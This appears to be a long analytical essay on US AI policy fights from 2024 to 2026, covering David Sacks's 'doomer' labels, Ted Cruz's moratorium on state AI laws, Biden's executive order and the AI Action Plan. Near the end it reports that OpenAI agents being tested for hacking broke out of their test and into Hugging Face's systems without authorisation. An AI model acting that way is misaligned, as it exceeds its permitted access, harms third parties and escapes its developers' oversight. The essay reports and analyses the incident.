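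Cruz was much ruder in June, when he told the Daily Caller News Foundation that any Republican who voted to remove the moratorium would be surrendering the AI race to China and should buy a T-shirt supporting the "DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] speech police". He predicted that people who asked AI for directions to a supermarket would instead be told how to arrange a sex transition for their child.

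This was an absurd description of any state's law, but the DEI insult had some connection to the laws he wanted to stop. Cruz had Colorado in mind, where a 2024 law requires companies to guard against discrimination when AI helps make decisions about things like jobs and loans. "Doomer" would have been an odd label for the law's supporters, since the law does not deal with extinction. "Left-wing" did not describe everyone involved either. Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, had endorsed the idea of a moratorium.

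Cruz also criticised a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed, almost certainly SB 1047 of 2024. He called it "so left wing that even [Newsom] wasn't willing to sign it". He didn't use "doomer", though it would have been a natural label. SB 1047 dealt with catastrophes that the largest models might cause, and one of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Palladium lists among the doomers' organisations.

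When the compromise collapsed, he listed on the Senate floor those who he said hated the moratorium, among them China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader, and transgender and left-wing groups. He did not mention effective altruists or the Republican governors who had written to the Senate a few days earlier.

One possible explanation is that Cruz had to keep Republican senators together, and they already had strong feelings about China, Newsom and DEI. He would first have had to explain to many of them what effective altruism was. Sacks had said on All-In that many Republicans did not know where the ideology came from, so he may have agreed with Cruz that they were unfamiliar with it and decided to teach them about it.

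In September Cruz returned to the language of his May statement. His remarks in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity* introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let a company request a two-year waiver from a federal rule that obstructed its use of AI. He applied the word "existential" to what the race with China meant for the economy and American values.

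### The 2024 letter about the Centre for the Governance of AI

Cruz had already tried to discredit a group associated with AI safety. On 21 November 2024 he asked the attorney general, Merrick Garland, to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI should have registered as a foreign agent. The Centre is a British non-profit that began at Oxford University and has received grants from Open Philanthropy, which made it a useful example for anyone who wanted to accuse effective altruist donors of running AI policy.

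Cruz did not mention the donors in the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He described the Centre's purpose as "left-wing social policy" because its website listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. He claimed that "technocrats and academics" were using talk of safety to gain control over AI and what people could say. He quoted the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on "epidemics of automated fake news", although Bengio is better known for warning that people could lose control of AI.

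Cruz's method resembles the one Sacks used six months later. Both men treated stated safety concerns as cover for a wish to control AI, and both relied heavily on connections between organisations. Cruz pointed out that the Centre was hosting a conference with the UK AI Safety Institute, had lobbied officials in Washington and had commented on proposed federal guidance. But he portrayed foreign governments and censors as being in charge, while Sacks later gave that role to billionaires and their grantees.

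Cruz presented a weak legal case. The Foreign Agents Registration Act applies to people who do political work in the United States on behalf of a foreign principal, such as a government or organisation. Most of his evidence showed that the Centre was foreign: its leaders lived in Britain and its American branch had only a "virtual office". He described joint research and a shared conference but no instruction or payment from the British government, and he did not make clear who was supposedly acting for whom. The letter is a precedent for attacking a safety group by questioning its loyalties, but not for using the labels "doomer" or "effective altruist".

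### The House hearing of September 2025

The Judiciary subcommittee's hearing on 18 September had a mocking title, *AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?* California and Europe were the main targets of criticism. Darrell Issa, the California Republican who chaired it, said that Americans innovated, China duplicated and Europe regulated. He then complained that his own state was trying to rival the European Union.

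Kevin Kiley, another California Republican, also wanted a national law to stop California from setting AI policy for everyone. He doubted that a legislature that struggled with roads and forest management should regulate the most powerful technology in history. But his other reasons, recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), resembled those of the people Sacks called doomers. Kiley said AI might cross a threshold, such as the ability to improve itself, after which its progress would be very hard to stop. He wondered whether the technology would be "aligned with and beneficial to humanity", and wanted more federal support for research on that problem. He said "we only get one shot at" getting this right.

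Kiley saw this as an argument against leaving AI models to the states. He reasoned that state experiments make sense when other states can learn from a failure, but that nobody could learn much from an irreversible one. One witness, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas law school, made a similar argument about biological weapons. He said AI had made them easier to create, and concluded that the national government should have sole authority over how companies train the most advanced models.

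A person who fears an AI catastrophe can therefore support preemption, so on this question the label does not reliably indicate even what someone wants Congress to do. The fear matters more in disputes over what a national law should contain, since Kiley would presumably want stricter rules than Cruz.

### The argument for the moratorium

Supporters of the moratorium made a serious argument that had nothing to do with their opponents' motives. The Senate committee's collection of endorsements and the House testimony contain most of it. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

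1. States are passing AI laws that differ from one another, and many more are on the way.
2. Obeying many different laws is expensive, and small companies can least afford it.
3. A developer cannot practically train a separate model for every state, so the rules of one large state affect the whole country.
4. The extra cost and delay would help China overtake the United States.
5. Falling behind China would be worse than suspending state AI laws for ten years, especially as general laws on matters like fraud would still apply.

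If all five are true, there is a good case for suspending the state laws. None of them is about the moratorium's opponents. A start-up's legal bills would be the same whether Dustin Moskovitz had funded every opponent or none of them.

The best reply is that legislators often depend on advocates for information, and biased advocates may mislead them. That is a fair reason to check an advocate's estimate of the chance of extinction. Bias matters much less when the objection is that a bill would stop Tennessee from enforcing one of its own laws, because anyone can read the bill and the law.

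On costs, Frazier cited a finding by Engine, a group that represents start-ups, that a company might pay outside lawyers $6,000 to change its privacy policy. He compared this with a typical $55,000 in monthly revenue and expenses. One such change a year would take less than 1 per cent of the annual total. Fifty changes, one for each state, would cost $300,000, or about 45 per cent. The true figure should be in between, because one set of changes could often satisfy several states. The research concerned privacy, and AI laws may cost more or less to obey.

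The claim that developers cannot train a separate model for each state is probably the strongest part of the case for the moratorium. Lieu, who opposed the moratorium, asked the witnesses to imagine one state that required no safety tests, another that required tests in 27 areas and a third that required them in 35. Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University who argued against broad preemption, conceded that a company would find this "very challenging".

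But this supports a much narrower law than the one the Senate deleted. Frazier himself wanted to leave states free to regulate how people use AI, for example in schools and hospitals, and to have only Washington regulate how models are developed. The moratorium covered both. A ban on political deepfakes does not require anyone to train a second model, so this part of the argument gives no reason to suspend such a ban.

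The prediction about China had the least evidence behind it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the House that European rules and excessive state rules could squeeze American companies and so weaken the country's effort to stay ahead of China. He proposed a "learning period moratorium". Neither he nor Cruz estimated how long the state laws would delay American companies, an estimate needed to weigh ten years without those laws against the danger of falling behind China.

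California is a difficult case for this view. It has passed more AI laws since 2016 than any other state, according to Stanford figures that The Markup cites. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, told the Judiciary hearing that the state is also home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. This suggests that a fairly active legislature and a successful AI industry can exist in the same place. It does not prove that the laws are harmless, because many of the companies arrived before the laws did, and stricter laws might still drive them away.

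Hank Johnson of Georgia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that other laws would protect the public during a moratorium. He was worried about the common law, the rules that courts develop case by case, which people rely on when they sue over a dangerous product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Supreme Court held that a federal law displacing state "requirements" for medical devices also displaced duties under the common law. Johnson feared that an AI moratorium would do the same. Frazier answered that common law survives unless Congress removes it in very clear language. Much would therefore depend on the moratorium's exact wording and how courts read it.

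### Why senators, governors and attorneys general objected

Johnson had in mind families such as that of Megan Garcia, who was suing the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She and other parents attended the hearing. Child safety had also been one of the main objections to the moratorium in June. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, said the moratorium would stop her state from enforcing protections against AI-generated child pornography. Cruz denied this, and his committee maintained that state laws on such material would remain in force. Cruz had recently helped pass the Take It Down Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, whether real or made with AI.

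Blackburn's other concern was musicians. Tennessee had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to stop people from copying an artist's voice without permission. Cruz insisted that the moratorium excluded the act "explicitly and unambiguously", since the moratorium spared laws of general application. This was less clear than he suggested. Most of the act protects a voice from any kind of copying, but one part makes companies liable for software whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised imitations. A company selling voice-cloning software could have argued that this part was a regulation of AI.

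Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, opposed the moratorium because he thought Cruz's drafting made it too risky. He said in late June that its "broad definitions and broad preemption" endangered Tennessee's ability to deal with future problems, as well as the ELVIS Act and a state privacy law. He also acknowledged Cruz's efforts to improve the text, and said he recognised the dangers of overregulation and of competition from China.

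Other objections were about the powers of the states. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to Senate and House leaders on 27 June. They praised the rest of Trump's budget bill but called the removal of state authority over AI "the antithesis of what our founders envisioned". A House hearing record also lists a 16 May letter to the Speaker from the National Association of Attorneys General (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Lieu later said that 17 Republican governors, 20 Republican attorneys general and 130 Republican state legislators had opposed the moratorium. StateScoop also reports strong opposition from state lawmakers and attorneys general.

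Some of these people were probably defending their own jobs, since few state officials want Congress to take away their powers. But they also had a substantial point. Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, asked Richards whether Congress had ever overridden state laws on a subject while it was still deciding what to do, and Richards could not think of an example. The 1998 moratorium on internet taxes comes fairly close, but it stopped states from collecting certain taxes rather than suspending rules that protected people from harm. Even Issa agreed in September that preemption "without a solution" would not be well received.

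*When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a joint letter by Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, gives a wider range of reasons. It acknowledges that AI could speed up disease detection, but lists deepfakes, misinformation, job losses and the exploitation of workers and consumers among the risks. Most of the signatories were state legislators. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor best known for arguing that AI companies exaggerate what their systems can do, also signed.

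The other kind of opponent Sacks described did exist. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group on Palladium's list, lobbied members of Congress against the moratorium. Its spokesman explained its opposition in terms of consumer protection and states' rights. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas non-profit, planned advertisements reminding conservative viewers of Fox News streaming and Newsmax that prominent conservatives had once worried about superhuman AI "going rogue". It intended to feature Cruz, among other politicians. The American Innovators Network paid for emails, calls and texts supporting the moratorium.

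Organised groups, including some worried about very powerful AI, campaigned against Cruz's moratorium. To show that they caused its defeat, Sacks would need evidence that they changed the minds of Blackburn, Skrmetti or the governors. Blackburn had a simpler reason to object, since her state has a large music industry and had passed a law to protect it the year before.

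## The labels and the case for the AI Action Plan

Three weeks after the Senate deleted the moratorium, the White House published its AI Action Plan. The administration had already withdrawn the main parts of Joe Biden's AI policy. Sacks used the labels to support this change. He said that effective altruists had designed Biden's policy to bring AI under central control, and that events had proved the doomers' forecasts wrong.

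### Biden's executive order and the diffusion rule

Biden signed a long executive order on AI in October 2023. It dealt with privacy, civil rights, immigration and much else, but critics concentrated on its reporting requirement. Using the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, Biden required developers to tell the Commerce Department if they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. They did not need permission to train the model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, so the threshold was about five times that.

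The January 2025 diffusion rule divided countries into three groups. Companies could send advanced chips fairly freely to 18 close allies, and hardly at all to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Most other countries faced caps on how much computing power they could import. This middle group included the Gulf states, but also Poland, Israel and Switzerland, so critics who said Biden had insulted America's friends had a point.

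The argument for scrapping both measures, as Sacks and his allies made it, goes roughly like this:

1. Effective altruists had great influence over the order and the diffusion rule.
2. They wanted "global AI governance", in which officials would decide who could build advanced AI.
3. Their policy also produced "woke AI".
4. The government therefore had to undo it.

### Who influenced Biden's policy

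There is decent evidence that people close to effective altruism influenced the order. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger (2023) wrote that his Politico colleague Brendan Bordelon had found the "fingerprints" of the RAND Corporation on it. RAND is a think tank that has advised the US military since the 1940s. According to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, Politico reported that RAND researchers had helped shape the order's requirements and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Politico also described RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and senior scientist Jeff Alstott as well-known effective altruists. Both had worked in Biden's White House.

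Open Philanthropy also set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, AI specialists who went to work in government departments and congressional offices. A donor who pays the salaries of people drafting AI policy can reasonably expect some influence over it, and it is reasonable for voters to want to know about that arrangement.

The evidence does not show that effective altruists controlled the order. A former Defense Department official told Fox News that Matheny was "at the heart of" a "Doomerism community". RAND, his employer, said he had "no role" in the order, but that doesn't rule out a role for his colleagues. Still, most of RAND's money comes from government, and the requirements its researchers are said to have influenced were a small part of an order that many other groups had also tried to shape.

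Some of those groups had quite different interests. In *Biden Administration made two announcements on AI* (2023), the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, praised the order's support for workers and innovation as well as its safety standards. Parts of the order were even consistent with Trump's earlier statements on responsible AI, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Should Keep His New AI and Crypto Czar, David Sacks, Accountable* (2024).

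The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) made Sacks's accusation more than a year before the All-In episode. The article described a draft bill that would have let officials impose a general moratorium on the most advanced AI. It conceded that the bill was unlikely to pass, but claimed that groups funded by Open Philanthropy were achieving the same result by placing effective altruists in the Biden administration. Its example was Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had joined the government's AI Safety Institute. But neither Biden's order nor Christiano's appointment gave officials the power to impose such a moratorium.

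The evidence for the diffusion rule is weaker and mostly concerns Ben Buchanan, Biden's White House adviser on AI. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* cites a description of him as one of the key architects of the limits on chip exports. He had come from a Georgetown University research centre that received large grants from Open Philanthropy, and he later advised Anthropic. In early 2025, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls.

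This shows that Buchanan moved among people who liked the rule, but not that their fear of extinction was the reason for it. Biden's stated purpose was to close the grey-market routes by which chips reached China, as Fortune (2025) reported that January. An official could support that goal without having any opinion about superintelligence.

The timing also counts against Sacks's claim that doomers rebranded themselves as China hawks after DeepSeek. Almost a year before DeepSeek's breakthrough, Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), an attack from the left, complained that effective altruist think tanks were pushing a hawkish line on China. It supports Sacks on one point, since it said the Biden White House had an "open-door policy" for these think tanks. But if it was right about their views, they were hawks well before DeepSeek gave them a supposed reason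 to rebrand.

### "Global AI governance" and "woke AI"

The investor Marc Andreessen made the strongest version of the claim about central control. On the podcast *Honestly* in December 2024, he said Biden officials had told him they did not intend to allow AI start-ups. MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026) reports that Sacks answered "True" when the clip circulated again in March 2026, and that he added that the officials had since gone to Anthropic.

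Andreessen's account is firsthand, so it is some evidence. However, he was recalling private conversations, he invests in AI start-ups, and the Biden administration never published a policy like the one he described. The reporting threshold affected only the very largest models. Biden's order also started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics and small companies access to computing power. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to leave AI to two or three firms. The Trump administration kept the pilot and proposed to build on it.

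Sacks's phrase "global compute governance" fits the diffusion rule better, because the rule did try to control who could own large amounts of computing power around the world. But the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Sacks signed, also tries to do this. The plan calls for new controls on parts for chip-making machines, closer monitoring of where American chips end up, and pressure on allies to adopt matching rules. Under the plan, the government could use tools such as secondary tariffs against allies that sell what the United States will not.

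They also wanted officials to explore ways of verifying the location of advanced chips, an idea that compute governance researchers had promoted for years. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres away. Light covers that distance in 5 milliseconds, half the time allowed for the round trip.

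The AI Action Plan does differ from Biden's policy. It accuses the United Nations and similar bodies of favouring burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and proposes a coalition led by Washington instead. It also calls for selling far more chips to friendly countries. Someone can prefer that policy to Biden's, but if international control of computing power is enough to make a policy effective altruist, then the plan Sacks signed is effective altruist too.

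A framework for managing AI risk from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, was better evidence for Sacks's charge of "woke AI" than Google's images were. It mentioned misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion, and the AI Action Plan told NIST to remove those references. Biden officials had therefore put some of these ideas into official guidance, though the guidance was voluntary and came out nine months before the order.

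It is harder to blame effective altruists for the provisions on bias in Biden's AI order. Some of the movement's fiercest critics are researchers who study racial and sexual bias in AI, and they think talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI systems already do. Biden tried to satisfy both groups in one order. Sacks treated the result as a single ideology, but it looks more like an ordinary political compromise.

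### Whether the policy had to go

To justify repealing the rules, Sacks needed to show that they did harm, and he argued that they did. Even if effective altruists had written every word of the rules, the government might still have been right to keep them, because people with odd motives sometimes propose good rules.

In late January 2025, David Sacks pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek's new model and said that Biden's executive order had "hamstrung" American companies, according to Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*. That claim is hard to accept, because probably no American company had yet released a model above the order's reporting threshold, and writing a report for the Commerce Department takes little time compared with the months spent training a model.

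His argument against the diffusion rule was more serious. He said it had "made diffusion a bad word" and that if America did not supply other countries with AI infrastructure, China would do so at a lower price, according to Wccftech's *Chinese AI Models Trail U.S. by Just 3 to 6 Months*. Fortune, however, noted that DeepSeek itself had called access to chips its biggest bottleneck, which is good evidence that controls on China worked to some extent. It is less relevant to caps on Poland, which had to be justified by the risk that chips would leak from there to China. The administration could have kept the controls on China and dropped the caps on Poland, and the argument about effective altruists does not help in choosing between the two policies.

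### What the Action Plan contains

The White House's AI Action Plan does not use the words "doomer" or "effective altruist", and it does not mention superintelligence or human extinction. Sacks signed it with Michael Kratsios and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The plan calls Biden's actions on AI "dangerous" and promises to reject "radical climate dogma", but it does not attack anyone for fearing AI or say who had paid for Biden's policy.

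Much of the AI Action Plan is about removing rules. It told the White House science office to ask businesses which federal regulations held AI back, and told agencies to revise or repeal those that did. It ordered a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, in case they overly burdened AI companies. It also called for agencies to consider a state's AI laws before giving it money, an approach that Trump's December order took further.

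The AI Action Plan's sections against "woke" AI are short. Besides changes to the NIST framework, the plan recommends that the government buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and that officials test Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda. It says that government should not interfere with free speech, but an official who refuses to buy a chatbot for being biased has to decide what an unbiased answer is, and the plan does not explain how.

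The rest of the AI Action Plan would surprise anyone who knew the administration's policy only from the All-In podcast. In its section on interpretability, which is research into how a model arrives at its answers, the plan acknowledged that experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". It called for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, to run a programme on interpretability, resistance to deliberate manipulation, and "AI control". In AI safety research, "control" usually means preventing a system from doing serious damage even if it is trying to. The plan did not define the word, and it justified the programme mainly by the military's need for predictable systems. Still, the programme is very close to the research that Open Philanthropy had been funding.

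The AI Action Plan also assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks. CAISI was to work with developers to check whether these models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It had been Biden's AI Safety Institute until Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it in June 2025, seven weeks before the plan came out. He complained at the time, in a statement that Platformer quotes, that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

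The AI Action Plan was stricter about biological weapons than Biden's order in one respect. A would-be attacker who gets the design of a virus from an AI model still needs the genetic material, and specialist companies make DNA to order. They can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check the customer's identity. Biden had already told agencies to make researchers with federal funding buy from companies that did this, but the system relied on the companies' word. The AI Action Plan called for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", and for a way for companies to share information about suspicious customers.

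Business leaders liked the plan, mostly for other reasons. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, welcomed its focus on AI's "positive benefits" in a collection of endorsements reproduced by the American Presidency Project. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* (2025) also welcomed the plan, especially its safety research and testing, but asked for stronger export controls and rules requiring developers to disclose how they test their models. Less than two months earlier, Sacks had called Anthropic part of a tightly wound ideological network.

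The plan omitted what safety advocates most wanted, a legal duty on developers. Biden's order compelled the largest companies to report their test results, while CAISI would depend on voluntary cooperation. Sacks had accepted much of his opponents' account of the dangers but rejected requiring companies to do anything about them.

### Vance in Paris and the launch in July

Vice President JD Vance had been much more dismissive in February 2025, when he told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He said safety concerns would not all "go out the window", but he spent very little of the speech on them. He too complained about an AI system that had depicted George Washington as Black. Like the plan, the speech used neither label.

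The AI Action Plan quoted one sentence from Vance's speech, which said heavy regulation would unfairly help established companies and paralyse a very promising technology. It also repeated his promises to keep AI free of ideological bias and to put workers first. The plan differed from the speech mainly in how it treated danger. Vance made danger sound like an excuse for people who did not want to build anything, whereas the plan listed particular dangers and said which agency should study each one.

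At the launch, administration officials talked mainly about winning. In the press release *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Rubio called victory in the AI race "non-negotiable", and Kratsios also spoke of American dominance. Sacks said the country had to put workers at the centre and avoid "Orwellian uses of AI". The release has no statement from Sriram Krishnan, who helped shape the plan but did not sign it.

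Sacks (2025) went into more detail on 26 July in a thread on X about Trump's speech that week, without using either label. He attacked "WokeAI" and repeated Trump's complaint that Biden's export limits had driven friendly countries towards China. But he also devoted a post to "sensible risk mitigation", quoting Trump as saying that AI brought "peril as well as" progress.

Sacks posted the thread on his personal account, which he also used two weeks later to say that "Doomer narratives" were wrong, so the choice of account does not explain why the thread left out the labels. He seems to have dropped them when he wanted to win support for the administration's programme from everyone, including people who were nervous about AI, and to have used them when he wanted to discredit his opponents.

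### The forecasts about China

His case that doomers had been wrong began with China. In his June post on DeepSeek, he listed forecasts without naming anyone who had made them.

People did claim that China was a long way behind. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, argued that Chinese language models lagged well behind American ones, that censorship would hold Chinese developers back, and that the United States could therefore regulate AI without losing its lead. Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Sam Altman, had ties to effective altruist organisations, so Sacks's criticism did apply to her. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whom few people would call a doomer, also said in 2024 that America was two or three years ahead.

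In June 2025, Sacks put America's AI lead at "maybe" three to six months, according to PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun*. If he was right, anyone who had expected a lead of several years to last was wrong. The White House explained that he meant models, not chips, where America's lead was larger. The distinction matters because supporters of export controls were relying on the lead in chips.

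The forecast that China would put stability first held up less well than its proponents hoped, since Chinese censorship did not prevent DeepSeek from building a strong model. China's leaders had shown that they cared about AI in 2017, when they announced a plan to lead the world in it by 2030. Careful writers had claimed only that Beijing was not racing to build AGI, and a good chatbot from a private company does little to refute that.

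Nobody has tested whether China would slow its AI development if America did. A reader who replied to *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* called the idea that China would never follow an American slowdown "still your own theory". He agreed that people had underestimated Chinese AI and had not expected China to publish its models openly, and he thought they should change their minds about both.

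Sacks also wrote that many doomers had tried to ban American models that people now use every day. The best-known such proposal was a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause would have delayed some of today's models but not banned them. Elon Musk signed the letter, and later founded xAI and spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump.

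### The "Goldilocks" post

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks posted an argument against the forecast of a rapid take-off, in which one self-improving model leaves its rivals behind. He observed that the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising in different things, such as coding or mathematics. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the post in full.

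Sacks reasoned that a rapid take-off would have put one company far ahead, and that because no company was far ahead, no such take-off had happened. The argument is valid, and no company was far ahead in August 2025. But this shows only that a rapid take-off had not happened by then. It would refute the doomers' forecast only if they had predicted a take-off by that date.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the most pessimistic of the well-known doomers, argued in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson that a single AI project could suddenly leap ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected many systems to improve together, and the world Sacks described looks more like the one Hanson expected. But Yudkowsky gave no date, so one year of close competition is at most modest evidence against his view.

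*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, is easier to check. In it, a leading American company automates most of its own programming early in 2027, uses that automation to speed up its research, and reaches superintelligence around the end of the year. *AI 2027* also predicted that several companies would be fairly close together in 2025, which matched Sacks's observations.

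Others who feared catastrophe expected gradual change rather than a sudden take-off. Christiano, whose government job had alarmed The Federalist, expected in 2018 that the world economy would double within four years before it ever doubled within one, which would give everyone some warning. He still thought people might lose control of AI gradually, by handing more and more decisions to systems they did not understand. Competition between five companies would not prevent that, and might encourage it, since each would worry about falling behind.

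Sacks qualified some of his claims, writing that the race was "highly dynamic" and that the situation "could change". Tyler Cowen, the economist who wrote the Marginal Revolution post, agreed with him but questioned utopian forecasts as well as gloomy ones. Cowen was very pleased with GPT-5 and saw no sign in it of either extreme.

Sacks thought the most likely bad outcome was instead an alliance between one powerful company and the state, which would use AI for censorship. This is closer to the doomers' worry than he seemed to notice. They fear a rapid take-off partly because it would give a single company, or a single machine, power that nobody could check. Both sides want to avoid that and disagree mainly about how likely it is and whether competition is enough to prevent it.

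| Forecast Sacks attributed to doomers | Someone who made it, or something close | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The US is years ahead of China | Toner, Xiao and Ding; Schmidt | Wrong about models by mid-2025, on Sacks's own estimate |
| China's leaders do not care much about AI | Sacks named nobody; careful writers said only that Beijing was not racing to AGI | Wrong as he put it; the narrower claim is unsettled |
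| China will put stability before disruption | Toner, Xiao and Ding, who expected censorship to slow developers | Mostly wrong about how far it would hold companies back |
| China will slow down if the US does | Sacks named nobody | Untested |
| One model will take off rapidly and leave the rest behind | Yudkowsky, without a date; *AI 2027*, for 2027 | Has not happened; too early to call refuted |

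### Competition since August 2025

Sacks had said that open models, which developers publish for anyone to download, offered 80 to 90 per cent of the capability at a fraction of the cost. Open models remained competitive over the following year, which supported his view. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that they were about three months behind the best closed models on average.

In a July 2026 post, Sacks used the Chinese model Kimi K3 as an argument against regulation. Anthropic had just proposed that the government should have the power to block the release of advanced models that failed independent safety tests. In *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Axios interpreted his post as a reply that China would carry on without approval requirements while America built them. Gary Marcus accepted in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China was catching up,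 but denied that too much American AI regulation was the reason. Marcus has the stronger argument about the past, since Trump had revoked Biden's AI order 18 months earlier and Congress had passed no broad AI law. Sacks could still be right that strict rules would make things worse from now on.

Strong open models also create a problem for his August argument. They make it less likely that one company will control everything, but nobody can withdraw a model once its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. If an open model became good enough to help with a biological weapon, competition would spread that danger as well as the power. The AI Action Plan supported both open models and tests for weapons risks, but did not say what the government should do with an open model that failed.

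Comparisons of released models are also limited because a company using AI to improve its AI would see the effects internally first, and might not release its best model. Dave Kasten, an AI policy commentator quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, pointed out that Anthropic's staff had been using its Mythos model for about a month before the government knew of it. A month is not long, but it could matter a good deal if progress became very fast, and comparisons of released models would not show that lead.

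### Automated research and the Hugging Face break-in

The companies' own plans fit Sacks's view less well. In October 2025 OpenAI said it aimed to build an automated research intern. If AI systems do a growing share of the work of improving AI, the first step in the take-off scenario has begun.

That step would not be enough by itself, because the take-off story also requires each improvement to speed up the next. Developers benefit from looking advanced, so outsiders have good reason to check their claims that this is happening.

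In August 2025, Sacks had also relied on the claim that AI models were "still at zero" when it came to setting their own objectives. He said people had to prompt them heavily and check their output. An incident in July 2026 bears directly on this claim. OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that act on their own for long periods, could hack. Over three days, many of them broke out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

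Sacks's claim is consistent with this incident if he meant it very literally. People had given the agents their overall task, and a system that breaks the rules while carrying out a task has not necessarily set itself a new goal. But nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and nobody reviewed the attack beforehand. His post was reassuring mainly because it described a person reading each answer, and that description did not fit agents that broke into another company's systems.

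The break-in does not support the whole doomer forecast either. The agents were not superintelligent, OpenAI moved to contain them once it understood what had happened, and no company gained a large lead over its rivals as a result. The break-in does support an older, more modest argument for worrying about AI, which is that developers cannot fully check what their training has produced. The Action Plan had conceded much the same thing in its discussion of interpretability.

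Predictions about jobs fall somewhere in between. Sacks had called the gloomiest ones as overhyped as AGI. Lichtenberg countered with a survey in which announced layoffs had jumped by 140 per cent in July 2025, with nearly half linked to AI and "technological updates", a category so broad that it could include almost any new software. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. That decline falls short of the apocalypse Sacks was mocking, but it could still be serious for new graduates.

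### The administration turns to testing

By May 2026 the administration was using CAISI, the testing body that the Action Plan had kept. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release, and Platformer wrote that the result looked very much like the system under Biden. That month technology billionaires persuaded Trump to back away from an executive order on AI, according to Kahn (2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). He later signed one with a 30-day review period for new models.

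Dean Ball, who had helped draft the Action Plan, thought the order was a mistake. Transformer quotes him as calling it "a significant loss for the Sacks/accelerationist wing". Sacks had left the czar's post by then but did not change his mind. In August 2026 he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries do well under safety regulation.

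## Investors and companies that used the labels

Many of Sacks's allies in these disputes were investors or companies with money at stake. Some called their opponents doomers, while others mostly funded the campaign against regulation and used different words for their opponents. In September 2025 the chip company Nvidia used "doomer" while fighting a Republican bill in Congress.

### What the investors said and wanted

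Marc Andreessen had used the word "doomer" since at least June 2023, when he wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that professional AI safety researchers were "paid to be doomers". He later told a story about Biden officials and AI start-ups that suggested what such people might do with power. By 2025 he and Ben Horowitz, his partner in the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted Congress to set one national policy for AI. Their firm argued that governments should punish harmful uses of AI and mostly avoid regulating how models are built.

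Horowitz's part in the dispute is easier to document from his donations than from any remark about doomers. The same is true of Joe Lonsdale, an investor and co-founder of the data company Palantir.

In the May 2025 episode of All-In, Sacks's fellow hosts asked little of Washington. They discussed the budget bill without mentioning its moratorium on state AI regulation, which Congress was about to decide on.

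### Nvidia and the chip bill

In January 2025 Nvidia made an ordinary business complaint about Biden's diffusion rule, calling it "misguided" and praising the first Trump administration for letting American industry "compete and win on merit". When Anthropic defended the rule and asked for tighter controls, Nvidia accused it of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", Fortune reported.

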